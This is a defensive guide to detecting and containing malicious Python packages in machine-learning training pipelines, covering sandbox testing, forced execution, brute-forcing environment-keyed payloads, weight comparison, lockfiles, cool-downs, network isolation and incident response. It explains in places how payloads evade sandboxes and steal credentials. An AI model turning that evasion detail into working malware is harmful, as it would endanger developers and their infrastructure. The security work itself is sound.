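*DySec* reports 78.65% fewer missed packages than static analysis, which examines code without running it. This figure comes from a second test, on 1,000 newer packages, in which DySec missed 19 malicious packages and a static classifier missed 89. The best static classifier missed 70. In the main test, one static classifier missed 42 malicious packages, ten fewer than DySec's best classifier, but it raised more false alarms.

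The system flagged 11 packages that PyPI treated as harmless, and the researchers judged six of them malicious. PyPI removed four of the six and defended the other two, a network proxy and a printer library that included a general-purpose network tool.

DySec's published procedure runs `pip install` and then `pip list`, but never imports the package. Most of the recorded attacks on machine-learning packages ran at import or when Python started. The `pip list` command would trigger a startup hook, but code that waits for an import would stay inactive. The procedure also accepts only `.zip` and `.tar.gz` files, which excludes wheels. The Raspberry Pis that ran the packages had no Nvidia GPU and couldn't directly run programs compiled for ordinary x86 servers. The researchers had Nvidia A100 GPUs, but used them only to train and run the classifiers.

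Mehedi, Jurdak and colleagues (2025) chose a 120-second observation period for the *QUT-DV25* dataset after watching 64 high-risk packages for between 60 and 600 seconds and seeing no new behaviour after 120. Even if those 64 were a random sample, up to 4.6% of such packages could still do something new later (at 95% confidence). The test also could not reveal payloads that wait for a week.

In the follow-up *eDySec*, Mehedi, Jurdak and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network to raise accuracy to 99% on the same dataset. They warn that the system may miss payloads that need a particular operating system, hardware profile, command-line argument or delay. A better classifier can't fix this, because the recordings contain only what the packages did on a Raspberry Pi.

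### OpenSSF's Package Analysis

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, runs a public project that tests new packages from several indexes. According to OpenSSF's *Package Analysis*, the project records the files, addresses and commands that a package uses, and looks for changes in its behaviour over time. Google (2022) reported about 200 malicious packages found on npm and PyPI in just over a month. These were easy cases because, as OpenSSF noted, the packages did not disguise their behaviour.

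The project was still finding malware in February 2026, when it flagged a package for contacting a suspicious domain (OSV, *Malicious code in osopackagepy (PyPI)*, 2026). An automated check by OpenSSF (2026) on 25 May found 30 code changes in the previous 90 days, but no activity on reported issues. Some of those changes may be automatic dependency updates, which the project has turned on.

Auditors can also run the tool themselves. The instructions from OpenSSF include a command for testing a local wheel:

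```
scripts/run_analysis.sh -ecosystem pypi -package tickbar \
    -local /path/to/tickbar-0.9.4-py3-none-any.whl
```

This tests tickbar in OpenSSF's standard sandbox, which may differ from leaf-sorter's training server in ways that a payload could check.

### How much one run covers

Ohm and colleagues point out that a sandbox may not meet a payload's activation conditions, and that the people running it may not know what those conditions are. To see how much one run leaves out, suppose an auditor varies four things when testing tickbar:

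- **GPU:** none, a consumer card or a data-centre card
- **Framework:** tickbar alone, or after the program has loaded mossnet, leaf-sorter's training framework
- **Processes:** one or eight
- **Date:** today or a year from now

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. A default sandbox usually covers one of them, and leaf-sorter's real training job uses another:

| GPU and date | Alone, one process | Alone, eight processes | With mossnet, one process | With mossnet, eight processes |
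|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, today | Default sandbox | – | – | – |
| None, next year | – | – | – | – |
| Consumer, today | – | – | – | – |
| Consumer, next year | – | – | – | – |
| Data-centre, today | – | – | – | Real training job |
| Data-centre, next year | – | – | – | – |

Suppose that each run takes 15 minutes and that the eight-process runs use eight GPUs where there are any. With assumed rental prices, the whole grid is cheap:

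| Hardware | Price per hour | Four one-process runs | Four eight-process runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No GPU | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Consumer GPU | $0.50 per GPU | $0.50 | $4.00 |
| Data-centre GPU | $4.00 per GPU | $4.00 | $32.00 |

Testing one package takes 24 runs and costs $40.70, so testing 60 packages separately would take 1,440 runs and cost about $2,440. Running the whole project instead tests all 60 at once, and the 12 combinations that include the framework would cost about $20.

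The larger problem is conditions that nobody thought to include. Each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of runs, so ten more would raise the cost of testing tickbar alone to about $41,700.

The grid's later date also covers only some date conditions. It would trigger a payload that waits until next month, but not one that runs only on 6 March, unless the auditor picked that day. Changing the clock can also interfere with the test. Secure connections may fail because most website certificates last less than a year, and malicious code can get the real date from a server.

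### A short, realistic training job

A team can't test every combination, but it can test the one it uses in production. For leaf-sorter, the test could go like this:

1. Rent a machine of the same type as the training server, in a separate cloud account with no real data or keys.
2. Add decoy credentials, such as a cloud key with no permissions that raises an alert when somebody tries it.
3. Start recording files, processes and network connections, with the network log on a separate machine that the packages can't alter.
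4. Install every package from the project's lockfile and run the normal training script on public photographs for a few hundred steps. Include evaluation, saving the model and loading it again.
5. Repeat the job with the previous lockfile and investigate any new file access, process or address.

Running the project's own script keeps its imports in the right order. This matters for attacks such as DevGating, whose payload stayed encrypted unless the program had already loaded the `requests` library.

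Packages also need to be run together, because some malicious packages can't run their payload alone. CERT.at (2025), Austria's national computer security team, analysed a package called aiohappyeyeball that only stored an encrypted file, while other packages contained the code to decrypt it. SC Media describes langchain-core-mcp, whose startup hook searched Python's folders for a payload that the package didn't contain.

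The auditor should also match the production server's language settings and processor count, and remove environment variables that identify a CI job. Cutting off the network can hide a payload, so it is better to answer address lookups normally, allow connections only to the sites that training needs, and log every other attempt. Blocking those connections may prevent a second program from downloading, but an attempt by tickbar to contact an unknown server is reason enough to reject the release.

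Decoy credentials can reveal theft that the network log misses, such as when a package hides a key in encrypted traffic to a permitted site. The team should leave the alerts on these decoys active for at least several days after the test, because a thief may not try a stolen key immediately.

### Following both sides of a branch

An analyst can also make a program behave as though a condition were true. Suppose tickbar contained this code:

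```
if torch.cuda.device_count() >= 8:
    refresh_cache()
```

On a laptop without a GPU, `device_count` returns zero and `refresh_cache` never runs. Using a technique called forced execution, the analyst can replace `device_count` with a function that always returns 8, then rerun the program to see what `refresh_cache` does.

Symbolic execution is more systematic. A tool treats the GPU count as an unknown, *n*, and follows both branches, recording that one requires *n* ≥ 8 and the other *n* < 8. It can then calculate a value that leads to each branch. The auditor can also use the result to identify which machines were at risk.

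Both methods become impractical if the analyst tries to cover a whole framework. Twenty independent yes-or-no conditions have 1,048,576 combinations, and a large library has thousands of conditions. The analyst can instead force one condition at a time, first to true and then to false. This takes 40 runs for 20 conditions but can miss a payload that needs two conditions at once. The branches that looked suspicious during code review are a sensible place to start.

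Forced runs can also mislead. Code that expects eight GPUs may crash before it reaches the payload, and a program may do something alarming in a state it could never reach normally. Replacing a Python function has no effect on a native extension that queries the GPU driver directly.

Neither method can decrypt an environment-keyed payload by itself. The key comes from the victim's environment, so skipping the check makes the program decrypt the payload with the wrong key and produce meaningless data. With GPUGate, by contrast, an analyst could have obtained the correct key by supplying a longer GPU name, because the key was in the malware.

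### Recovering a key by trying every value

The package's code usually shows what kind of value the decryption key is derived from and how. An analyst can write a separate program that derives a key from every plausible value and tries each key on the payload, without running anything it decrypts.

SafeDep found that mathmain, the npm package whose key came from the user's data, used AES-GCM encryption, which gives an error when the key is wrong, so an analyst guessing keys can easily recognise the right one. The package also decrypted a short file name first, so each guess requires little decryption. However, it calculated the key with scrypt, a function that programmers can make deliberately slow, which can slow the search.

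The assumed rates in the table are 20 guesses a second for a slow function on one processor core and 10 billion a second for a fast function on one powerful GPU. The first three counts are generous estimates.

| Source of the key | Possible values | Slow function | Fast function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU model name | 2,000 | 100 seconds | Under a second |
| Name of a loaded module | 5,000 | About 4 minutes | Under a second |
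| GPU name and module name together | 10 million | 6 days | Under a second |
| Network card's hardware address | 2⁴⁸, about 281 trillion | 446,000 years | 8 hours |
| Random machine identifier | 2¹²², about 5 × 10³⁶ | 8 × 10²⁷ years | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ years |

GPU and module names are easy to search because they come from public lists, and a determined analyst can also search the combinations of the two. A Linux machine identifier, however, typically contains 122 random bits, and a million GPUs would need about 17 trillion years to try every possible value.

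A possible victim has a much easier search than an outside analyst. A company with 500 training machines can test all their identifiers in 25 seconds, even with the slow function. A match would show that the attacker targeted that machine and would let the company read the payload. If nothing matches, the target may be a machine the company has already deleted, or it may be another company.

### Comparing training before and after an update

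A sandbox log may show nothing unusual if a malicious package only alters the model. To check for such changes, an auditor can train for a few steps with the old release, repeat the same steps with the new one, and compare the weights.

Both runs should start from the same saved weights and use the same batches of data on the same machine, with only one package changed. The auditor also fixes the random seeds, the starting values for random-number generators, and tells PyTorch to use repeatable calculations:

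```
torch.manual_seed(0)
torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)
torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False
```

Some GPU operations need an extra environment setting to give repeatable results, and other libraries have their own seeds. Running the old release twice shows whether the set-up is repeatable. If those two runs produce identical weights, any difference with the new release needs an explanation.

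A small calculation shows why altered training code can stand out. Suppose a weight is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the correction, is 0.2. One ordinary step gives:

```
0.5 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.480
```

Now suppose an attacker gives the ordinary loss a weight of 0.9 and adds a backdoor loss with a weight of 0.1 and a gradient of −0.5. The combined gradient is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.13, and the step gives:

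```
0.5 − 0.1 × 0.13 = 0.487
```

The difference of 0.007 is about 70,000 times larger than a typical rounding error of 0.0000001. Some training methods hide such a difference in the weights at first. Adam, a common one, takes first steps of nearly the same size however large the gradient is, so the auditor should compare losses and gradients as well as weights.

The test is most useful for packages that shouldn't affect the calculations at all. If a new version of a progress-bar package changes the weights, something is wrong, although the cause may be innocent. For example, a harmless update might draw one extra random number, which changes every later one. Resetting the seeds before each step reduces this problem.

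A new version of torch often changes the order of calculations on a GPU, which produces small rounding differences that grow as training continues. Limiting the test to a few training steps keeps these differences small. The auditor can also repeat the test on a CPU in double precision, which makes rounding errors far smaller, but that run would miss tampering that happens only on a GPU.

A test that runs only the first few training steps would also miss the delayed version of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's loss attack, which did nothing until the loss fell below 2. Starting a second test from a checkpoint saved late in training would cover that case. To find changes made while the program saves the model, the auditor has to reload the file and compare it with the weights in memory. The comparison can't reveal stolen keys or tampering that was already present in the old release.

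A malicious package could also detect the test by calling a PyTorch function that reports whether repeatable calculations are on. Few production jobs use them because they can be slower. The auditor can repeat the comparison with the setting off, running each release several times to measure the normal variation, but would miss tampering smaller than that variation.

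## Controlling what is installed and limiting what it can do

Reading and running a package can't rule out a payload with a well-hidden activation condition. But a team can reduce how often new code gets onto its machines and limit what malicious code could steal or change there.

A few installer settings do much of the first job. For leaf-sorter, the project that classifies plant photographs, the team could add these lines to `pyproject.toml`, where uv reads them:

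```
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P7D"
no-build = true

[[tool.uv.index]]
name = "internal"
url = "INTERNAL_INDEX_ADDRESS"
default = true
```

The `exclude-newer` setting makes uv ignore releases less than seven days old, and `no-build` makes it reject source distributions. The index block replaces PyPI with the team's own package index. The matching pip settings are `uploaded-prior-to`, `only-binary` and `index-url`.

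### Lockfiles and hashes

A lockfile records the exact version of every package along with its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing a single byte of the file changes the hash, and the installer then refuses the file. In uv, `uv lock` writes the lockfile and `uv sync --locked` installs from it. With pip, the equivalent takes two commands:

```
pip-compile --generate-hashes requirements.in
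python -m pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt
```

Many teams use `pip freeze` to lock their dependencies, but PyPI points out that its output isn't a lockfile, because it contains package names and versions without hashes.

A lockfile keeps a malicious tickbar 0.9.4 off leaf-sorter's machines until somebody updates the file. The lockfile's hashes also prevent dependency confusion, because an attacker can copy a package's name and version number but not its hash.

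A hash identifies a file but doesn't show that it is safe. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *litellm supply chain attack and securing python dependencies* notes that hashes alone would not have caught the malicious March release of LiteLLM, because it was a real PyPI upload with valid hashes. A developer who updated the lockfile during the two and a half hours it was available would have locked the malware in. StepSecurity found that even the malicious startup hook had a correct hash in the wheel's own list of files.

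Python lockfiles also don't cover other software a project downloads. LiteLLM's build jobs installed the Trivy scanner with a plain `apt-get install` command, which fetched the newest version without checking it against a known hash, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*.

Choosing a version by its Git tag would not have been much safer. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* reports that the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, a ready-made step for running Trivy on GitHub, to malicious commits. The malware ran before the real scan, so the jobs appeared to finish normally. Because tags can move, PyPI recommends naming the exact commit. Container image tags can move too. Park's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) reports that in October the attacker replaced the LiteLLM images behind the tags `latest`, `main-latest`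 and `main-stable`. A team that specified the image by its digest, a hash of its contents, would not have received the replacement.

### An internal index and no source builds

An internal index is a server that holds copies of the packages a team has approved. If an installer uses no other index, dependency confusion attacks like torchtriton can't work. Teams therefore have to set `index-url`, which replaces PyPI, and avoid `extra-index-url`.

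Many index servers can automatically fetch a missing package from PyPI. This can bring back dependency confusion unless a rule stops the server from looking up the team's private package names there. The server is also a valuable target, since anyone who controls it can change every package the team installs.

The server is also a good place to enforce the other rules, because a developer or an AI coding agent can override a local setting with one command-line option. Real Python warns that agents can install malicious packages or packages whose names they made up, and advises requiring them to ask before installing anything. An agent that can reach only the internal index can't install an unapproved package from PyPI, even if it doesn't ask first.

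Refusing source distributions stops malicious build code from running, such as the code in the 2024 packages aimed at particular Macs. It also closes a gap in pip's hash checks, which don't cover the tools that pip downloads to build a source distribution. It doesn't protect against malicious wheels, which carried the malware in both LiteLLM attacks. If a package has no wheel for a given machine, the team can build one on an isolated machine and add it to the internal index.

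### Removing dependencies

Removing a package is the only measure that works against every attack on it, whatever condition activates the malicious code. The malicious mistralai release in May did not affect LiteLLM because LiteLLM had never depended on that package.

This command shows which packages brought tickbar into the project:

```
uv tree --invert --package tickbar
```

Leaf-sorter's author can't delete tickbar, because pictray needs it. The author could replace pictray or ask its developers to make the progress bar optional. Starting with direct dependencies is usually easier. For example, a project that reads its photographs from a local folder may not need Hugging Face's datasets library, and dropping it could remove more than 20 packages.

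A team can easily replace a progress-bar package with its own code, but a hand-written image decoder would probably contain security flaws that the established library fixed years ago.

### Cool-down periods

A cool-down period gives other people time to find a malicious release before a team installs it. PyPI uses three days in its examples and advises developers to set the rule for a whole machine, so that it applies to every installation. The length matters, as some earlier attacks show:

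| Attack | Time in public before removal or report | 3-day wait | 7-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Under 3 hours | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| torchtriton | About 5 days | Not avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| xz | About 5 weeks | Not avoided | Not avoided | Avoided |
| First DevGating packages | 69 days | Not avoided | Not avoided | Avoided |
| Package that stole Amazon keys, 2021–2024 | More than 3 years | Not avoided | Not avoided | Not avoided |

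The DevGating row gives the time from the start of the campaign to the public report, on the assumption that the first packages stayed on PyPI until then. A seven-day wait could still have kept out the campaign's two newest packages, which were only days old when the report appeared.

Waiting to install a new release helps only if somebody notices the attack during the wait, and activation conditions are meant to prevent detection. At the reporting rate of the March LiteLLM attack, a malicious release of a package with 41,000 downloads a week would produce four or five reports in its first week. If the payload ran on only one machine in a thousand, the same rate would produce about one report every four years.

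A long wait before installing a new release is most useful against the attacks that are easiest to find. Security companies that scan new releases can find a plainly written condition during the wait, but they would have more trouble with an encrypted or split payload.

A wait also delays security fixes. Real Python reports that attacks now arrive within hours of a fix, because AI makes it easier to work out from the fix how to exploit the flaw. If attacks begin six hours after a release, a team with a seven-day wait is exposed to them for six days and 18 hours. LiteLLM (2026) gives the same reason for its new private registry, through which it sends organisations fixes for the most severe flaws before publishing them.

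Teams can reduce this cost by exempting security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, already do so by default, according to PyPI. With pip, a user can bypass the wait for one exact version:

```
python -m pip install --uploaded-prior-to=P0D tickbar==0.9.5
```

Someone should read the changes in each exempted release, because the public has had no time to examine it. The exemption should cover only the package that needs it, but the command above also lifts the wait for tickbar's dependencies.

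Pip 26.0 accepts only a fixed cutoff date. PyPI announced relative periods such as `P7D` for version 26.1, so a team should confirm that its version accepts them. The installer also needs each file's upload time, which some private indexes don't provide. On an internal index, the team can apply the delay at the server, where the Python Developer Tooling Handbook suggests seven days.

### Trusted publishing and attestations

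Only a package's maintainers, not the team that installs it, can switch on trusted publishing. This setting gives the maintainers' release workflow a new short-lived token each time it runs, whereas a thief can use an ordinary publishing token long after stealing it.

Trusted publishing would probably have stopped the direct uploads to LiteLLM in March, provided that the project had also revoked its old tokens. LiteLLM and telnyx both adopted it afterwards. By the time of the October attack, Park notes, LiteLLM also had a separate repository for releases and signed container images. These measures didn't stop the attack, because the attacker could use the owner's stolen GitHub token to change the workflow that PyPI trusted.

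Releases made through trusted publishing can also carry an attestation, a signed statement of where a package file came from. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) distinguishes two kinds on PyPI. A publish attestation gives evidence about how a file reached the index, while a build-provenance attestation describes how somebody built it. In November PyPI added a security tab to its project pages to explain this information, after interviews showed that less experienced users often couldn't interpret it. An auditor can also check a file from the command line:

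```
pypi-attestations verify pypi --repository REPOSITORY_ADDRESS \
    pypi:tickbar-0.9.4-py3-none-any.whl
```

The check is most useful when a project's releases normally have attestations and a new one doesn't. That can reveal a file that somebody uploaded with a stolen token. A missing attestation means little for a project that has never used them.

The October release of LiteLLM is a harder test of attestations. LiteLLM's maintainers say that their own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware, but the signing details they give concern container images. The published accounts don't establish whether the PyPI files had attestations. The files may well have had them, because the standard GitHub action for trusted publishing creates them by default.

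If they did, the attestations would have been accurate and the check would have passed. A publish attestation would have named the usual release repository and workflow, because those did publish the files. It would not have described the code that the workflow fetched from the attacker's repository.

Comparing the release with its source would have been more informative. Singh found that the `v1.107.0` tag in LiteLLM's public repository pointed to a commit whose configuration gave the version as 1.108.0. The source distribution matched a later commit, apart from five edited files. Four of those edits also appeared in legitimate releases, and the fifth contained the malicious line. An attestation can identify the repository and commit to compare, but somebody still has to read the differences.

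### Support for lone maintainers

A volunteer who maintains a package alone may not have time to set up trusted publishing, and has nobody to approve a release. Companies that use the package can help with money or work. PyPI advises maintainers to use hardware security keys and require a review before each release, and a company could supply the keys and a reviewer.

Evidence that money helps is limited. Tsakpinis and colleagues cite earlier research in which donations did not consistently lead to more development, and another study in which the effect of donation platforms depended strongly on a project's size, maturity and community. They also cite a study of PyPI in which support from an organisation significantly influenced whether projects remained active. None of these findings shows whether malware is less likely to be published in supported packages.

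A package like mpmath already gets regular commits from one person, so a company that depends on it needs a second person to read those commits more than it needs further development. Paying someone the maintainer approves for a set number of review hours meets that need more directly than a general donation.

Choosing packages by popularity can miss important ones. In Tsakpinis and colleagues' data, packages' download counts and their importance in the dependency network had a rank correlation of only 0.31, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A company can start with the highest-scoring packages in its own audit. Few projects have donation links, but most list a working email address, so the company can ask the maintainer what would help.

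Supporting PyPI protects packages even if nobody has contacted their maintainers. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and outside funding pays for the two security specialists who handled the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks. Although PyPI quarantined telnyx automatically after reports from trusted researchers, this took over an hour longer than quarantining LiteLLM.

### Limiting what a training job can reach

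These controls make a malicious release less likely to be installed, but leaf-sorter's team should plan for one that is. Without isolation between packages, tickbar can use every permission that the training job has, so the team has to restrict the whole job.

Credentials are the first thing to restrict because attackers have targeted them most. A training job needs only to read one set of photographs and write one set of results. Cloud services can give it a temporary credential that has only those permissions and expires after about an hour. Tokens that can publish models or start new machines should stay on another computer.

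Temporary credentials reduce the damage from theft but can't prevent it. The October malware read the environment variables of every process it could access and requested the machine's temporary credentials from the cloud service. Its background program ran the stealer again every hour, so the thief could replace stolen credentials as they expired. Narrow permissions would still have limited what the thief could do, and disconnecting the machine would have stopped the thief from getting new credentials.

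The team can also deny all outgoing network traffic by default. If a separate machine copies the photographs to local storage first, leaf-sorter can train on one computer with no network at all:

```
docker run --rm --network none --gpus all \
    -v /data/leaves:/data:ro -v /runs/42:/results \
    leaf-sorter@sha256:DIGEST python train.py
```

The container can read the photographs but not alter them, and can write to only one folder outside itself, which holds the results. Training across several machines needs a private network between them, which the team can keep closed to the internet.

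Blocking traffic is safer than recording it and reviewing it later. The October malware sent its data to `litellm.dev`, a domain registered eight days before the attack, which a person reading a log could easily mistake for LiteLLM's own. It also encrypted the data, so a recording of the traffic would not show what the malware had stolen.

Any exceptions to the network limits should be narrow. Torchtriton sent stolen files out through DNS queries, so a firewall that blocks web traffic but allows any DNS query would have let them through. A rule that permits cloud storage should name the team's own storage account, because an attacker can rent space on the same service. Network limits can't stop a package from altering a model that the team later copies out itself.

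Building and training on separate machines keeps their secrets apart. The build machine needs internet access to download packages, but it doesn't need photographs, weights or cloud keys. The training machine then receives a finished image. After March, LiteLLM planned a similar separation, with unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments, according to its *security townhall updates*. A malicious scanner could not have reached the publishing token under that arrangement. The separation protects the model less well than the secrets, because an attacker who controls the build machine can still alter the image.

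Before using an image, the team can list its startup hooks. This command searches a copy of the image's files without starting the image's Python:

```
find IMAGE_FOLDER \( -name "*.pth" -o -name "*.start" \
    -o -name "sitecustomize.py" -o -name "usercustomize.py" \)
```

A few `.pth` files are normal. Setuptools, which torch requires, has usually installed one, and editable installs add them too. The team can keep a list of approved `.pth` files with their hashes and stop the build when a new one appears. A file's size doesn't reliably show whether it is malicious. The `.pth` file in LiteLLM 1.82.8 was 34,628 bytes long, but the one in the October release was only 12 bytes and imported a much larger file beside it.

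### Responding to a malicious package

When somebody reports a malicious release, the team must first find out which machines installed it. Lockfiles and build logs can show this for packages, but container images need a separate check. The October LiteLLM images stayed on Docker Hub until 14:20 UTC, 57 minutes after the PyPI files were frozen. Jensen and Wang explain that the company had to wake the people with access to the image registry. A team should decide beforehand who can shut off each system, and should give at least two people that ability. Copies can also survive in pip's cache or on an internal index after PyPI has removed the original.

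The affected machines should go offline before anyone changes a password or key. New credentials on a machine that is still running the October malware could be stolen within the hour. If the team needs to investigate, it can disconnect the machine but leave it running, because switching it off destroys whatever was in memory.

The next step is to use a clean computer to revoke every credential that the machine could read. Creating a new key isn't enough if the old one still works. Trivy's developers replaced some credentials after a break-in they disclosed on 1 March, but they missed others, and Pluto Security reports that the attackers used their remaining access on 19 March. The master key that LiteLLM failed to revoke in May still worked for an attacker 136 days later.

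LiteLLM was much more thorough in October. It assumed that the attacker had every token in the organisation, removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation, and began revoking tokens for every internal system and outside service. Most teams won't need to go that far for one infected training machine, but the inventory should include less obvious secrets, such as the browser passwords, Hugging Face tokens and AI coding tool settings on Park's list of what the October malware collected. Speed also matters, because Martin reported that the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials within hours.

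Uninstalling the package doesn't clean a machine. Running pip would trigger the October hooks again, so Park advises deleting the malicious files before reinstalling LiteLLM. It is safer to wipe the machine and rebuild it from an image the team made before the malicious release appeared. The image should be specified by digest, because a tag such as `latest` could bring the malware back.

Before wiping the machine, the team should look for anything the malware left running, because the same traces may exist on other computers. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* reports that the March malware installed a script called `sysmon.py` as a system service, which contacted the attacker's server every 50 minutes. An investigator who watched the network for half an hour could have missed this traffic. When Sonatype's researchers requested the next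 program, the server sent them a link to a music video instead.

On Linux, the search should cover system services, scheduled jobs, startup hooks, shell startup files and authorized SSH keys. The team should also check its cloud and GitHub accounts for new users, keys and workflows, since an attacker with a stolen credential can create these without accessing the infected machine again.

### Deciding whether to retrain

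A rebuilt machine may still hold a model that the attacker changed, although none of the eight recorded attacks on machine-learning packages is known to have altered a model, and most of the malware searched for keys. Retraining the model can cost far more than the rest of the response. It also doesn't help if the training photographs or code have been altered, because the new model would learn the same hidden behaviour.

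The case for retraining is that the October malware could download and run new code every hour, so analyzing the original files can't establish everything that happened on a particular machine. Accuracy tests offer little reassurance because the loss-function attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Extra training on clean data removed most of the hardware-triggered backdoors described earlier, but that doesn't show it would remove one learned over a whole training run.

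The team can often check a weights file against a hash recorded before the malicious release and stored where the training machine could not write. If the file still matches, the attack did not change it. This check also applies to models that the team trained elsewhere, because the thief may have used a stolen credential to replace them in storage.

| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| The weights match a hash recorded safely before the attack | Keep the model |
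| The malicious code was on a machine that could not write to the model, its data or its training code, and no stolen credential could either | Keep the model |
| A known credential stealer ran during training, with no sign of further commands | Repeat part of the training and compare the weights; retrain if they differ without explanation |
| The attacker could run new code on a machine with write access | Retrain from the last trustworthy checkpoint |
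| The same, with no trustworthy checkpoint | Retrain from the beginning, or stop using the model for anything where hidden behaviour could do serious harm |

Checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a program saves during training, make the fourth option practical. Suppose a training run takes 20 days and a malicious release arrives on day 15. If the checkpoint from the end of day 14 matches its recorded hash, the team has to repeat six days of training, or 30% of the work. If the training job could overwrite every checkpoint, the attacker could have changed them too, and the team may have to repeat all 20 days.

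Leaf-sorter is small enough to retrain overnight, so its team should retrain it even if tampering seems unlikely. A company whose model took months to train has a stronger reason to keep hashes and checkpoints out of the job's reach from the start.
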